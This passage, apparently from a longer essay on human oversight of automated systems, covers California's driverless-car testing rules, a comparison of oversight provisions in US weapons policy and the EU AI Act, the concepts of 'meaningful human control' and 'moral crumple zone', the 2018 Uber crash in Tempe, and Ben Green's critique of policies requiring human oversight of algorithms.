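California's rules for testing cars with no driver on board, which its Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in 2018, require a communication link to a remote operator. The link must show the car's location and status and let the operator and passengers talk if something fails. The operator needs the right class of driving licence and training from the company. The operator may be able to drive or stop the car remotely, but the rules do not require this. The closest the rules come to regulating staffing is requiring the company to explain how it will monitor all the cars it is testing. They set no maximum number of cars per person.

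A state law, Assembly Bill 1777, added duties from July 2026. Emergency crews must be able to reach a person at the company through a dedicated phone line and a voice link in the car. If officials close off an area, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to avoid it. This limit is useful because one command reaches every car at once, as a play does in a swarm. It helps less with cars that are already stuck, which someone must deal with one by one.

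No federal rule covered remote assistance when Waymo's request backlog occurred in San Francisco. A year earlier, in late 2024, a federal advisory committee had recommended emergency plans for transport systems, but Smith notes that the government has since disbanded the committee. Smith and Matt Wansley had also called for companies and regulators to plan for lost communications and for overwhelmed remote assistants and recovery crews. Smith wants local officials involved because they are often well informed and have little power.

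| Rule | What the person must know | What the person must be able to do | Limit on workload, decision time or machines per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | The weapon's status, and which actions are theirs | Use "appropriate" judgement, switch functions on and off | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The system's abilities and limits, the risk of over-reliance | Override its output, stop it safely | None, but two people must confirm some biometric matches |
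| California's 2018 testing rules | The car's location and status | Talk to passengers | None |

### What makes control meaningful

In the debate on autonomous weapons, the British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" to exclude cases where a person merely presses a button. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more exactly in 2018, with two conditions.

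The first condition is tracking, which means the system's behaviour has to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The Birmingham switcher failed to meet this condition when it took control from operators who had slowed down to read a hazard sign.

The second is tracing, which requires that, for any outcome, at least one person who designed or used the system understood what it could do and recognises that others may fairly hold them responsible. The plant workers who drove robots at Fukushima after brief training would have been poor candidates. An engineer or manager who chose the robots might have been a better one.

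The idea is less demanding than the three legal texts in that a machine could meet both conditions while running alone. It is more demanding in that a machine could fail both even if a person approved every step.

It is also hard to measure. Verhagen worked with experts on a method for judging traceability in firefighting teams from both objective indicators and reports by the people involved. In a later study of morally sensitive decisions, people preferred being more involved to giving the agent more autonomy. They also took on more moral responsibility when the agent explained the possible consequences.

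Verhagen sees this as a way to make people more morally aware, and it may be. But an explanation can make people feel more responsible without giving them more time or better options. An operator who reads that a stairwell may collapse, and has five seconds to choose between it and an equally bad one, will feel worse afterwards without having had any more control.

### When the overseer takes the blame

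The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system may similarly take the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

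A later case shows both sides of the argument. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. They also found that Uber kept automatic emergency braking off whenever the software was driving. The safety operator was looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

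The operator did something wrong, but the investigators also criticised Uber for poorly supervising its operators and failing to guard against complacency, which it could have expected from research on late takeovers. Uber had given one person a long, dull monitoring job, and only that person faced a criminal penalty when they did it badly.

One reply to Elish is that responsibility need not stop at the operator. Under the tracing condition, a designer or commander can also be responsible, and the US memorandum names commanders and agency heads. This reply answers the objection only if those people actually face consequences. It is usually easier to show that an operator looked away for five seconds than that a manager set up a job nobody could do well.

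### Can people do what the rules require?

Ben Green made a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and argued that people cannot provide the oversight these policies rely on. They defer to bad advice, override good advice and often cannot judge how accurate an algorithm is. He also argued that the policies cause harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems and for vendors and agencies to avoid responsibility for them.

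In the pathology experiment, switching to the AI's answer did more harm than good. That result and the average loss that Vaccaro and colleagues found both support much of the first claim.

But "unable" is too strong for some kinds of oversight. Human direction made a large difference in the one pair of CSIRO missions where a run went badly wrong, and a supervisor got a robot through the fog in the Subterranean Challenge. In both cases the robot was visibly stuck, and the operators had long practice. Many of the policies Green surveyed concern very different situations, such as an official seeing a risk score for a stranger and rarely learning whether it was right.

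Defenders of oversight rules can also reply that a weak check is better than none. That depends on what would have happened without the rule. If an agency would have used the system anyway, an overseer who catches one failure in ten is an improvement. If the agency approved the system only because a person would be watching, the fair comparison is with not using the system, and the overseer's presence is part of the reason the other nine failures happened.

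Green proposes putting the burden of proof on agencies, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public could then review and reject the plan. For a robot team, this would mean testing ordinary operators with the number of machines, the alert rate and the radio faults they will actually face. Such tests would be slow and expensive, and a test site can't reproduce every disaster, but they would provide the numbers missing from all three legal texts. The NASA-sponsored group on crew sizes is already doing something similar for aircraft.
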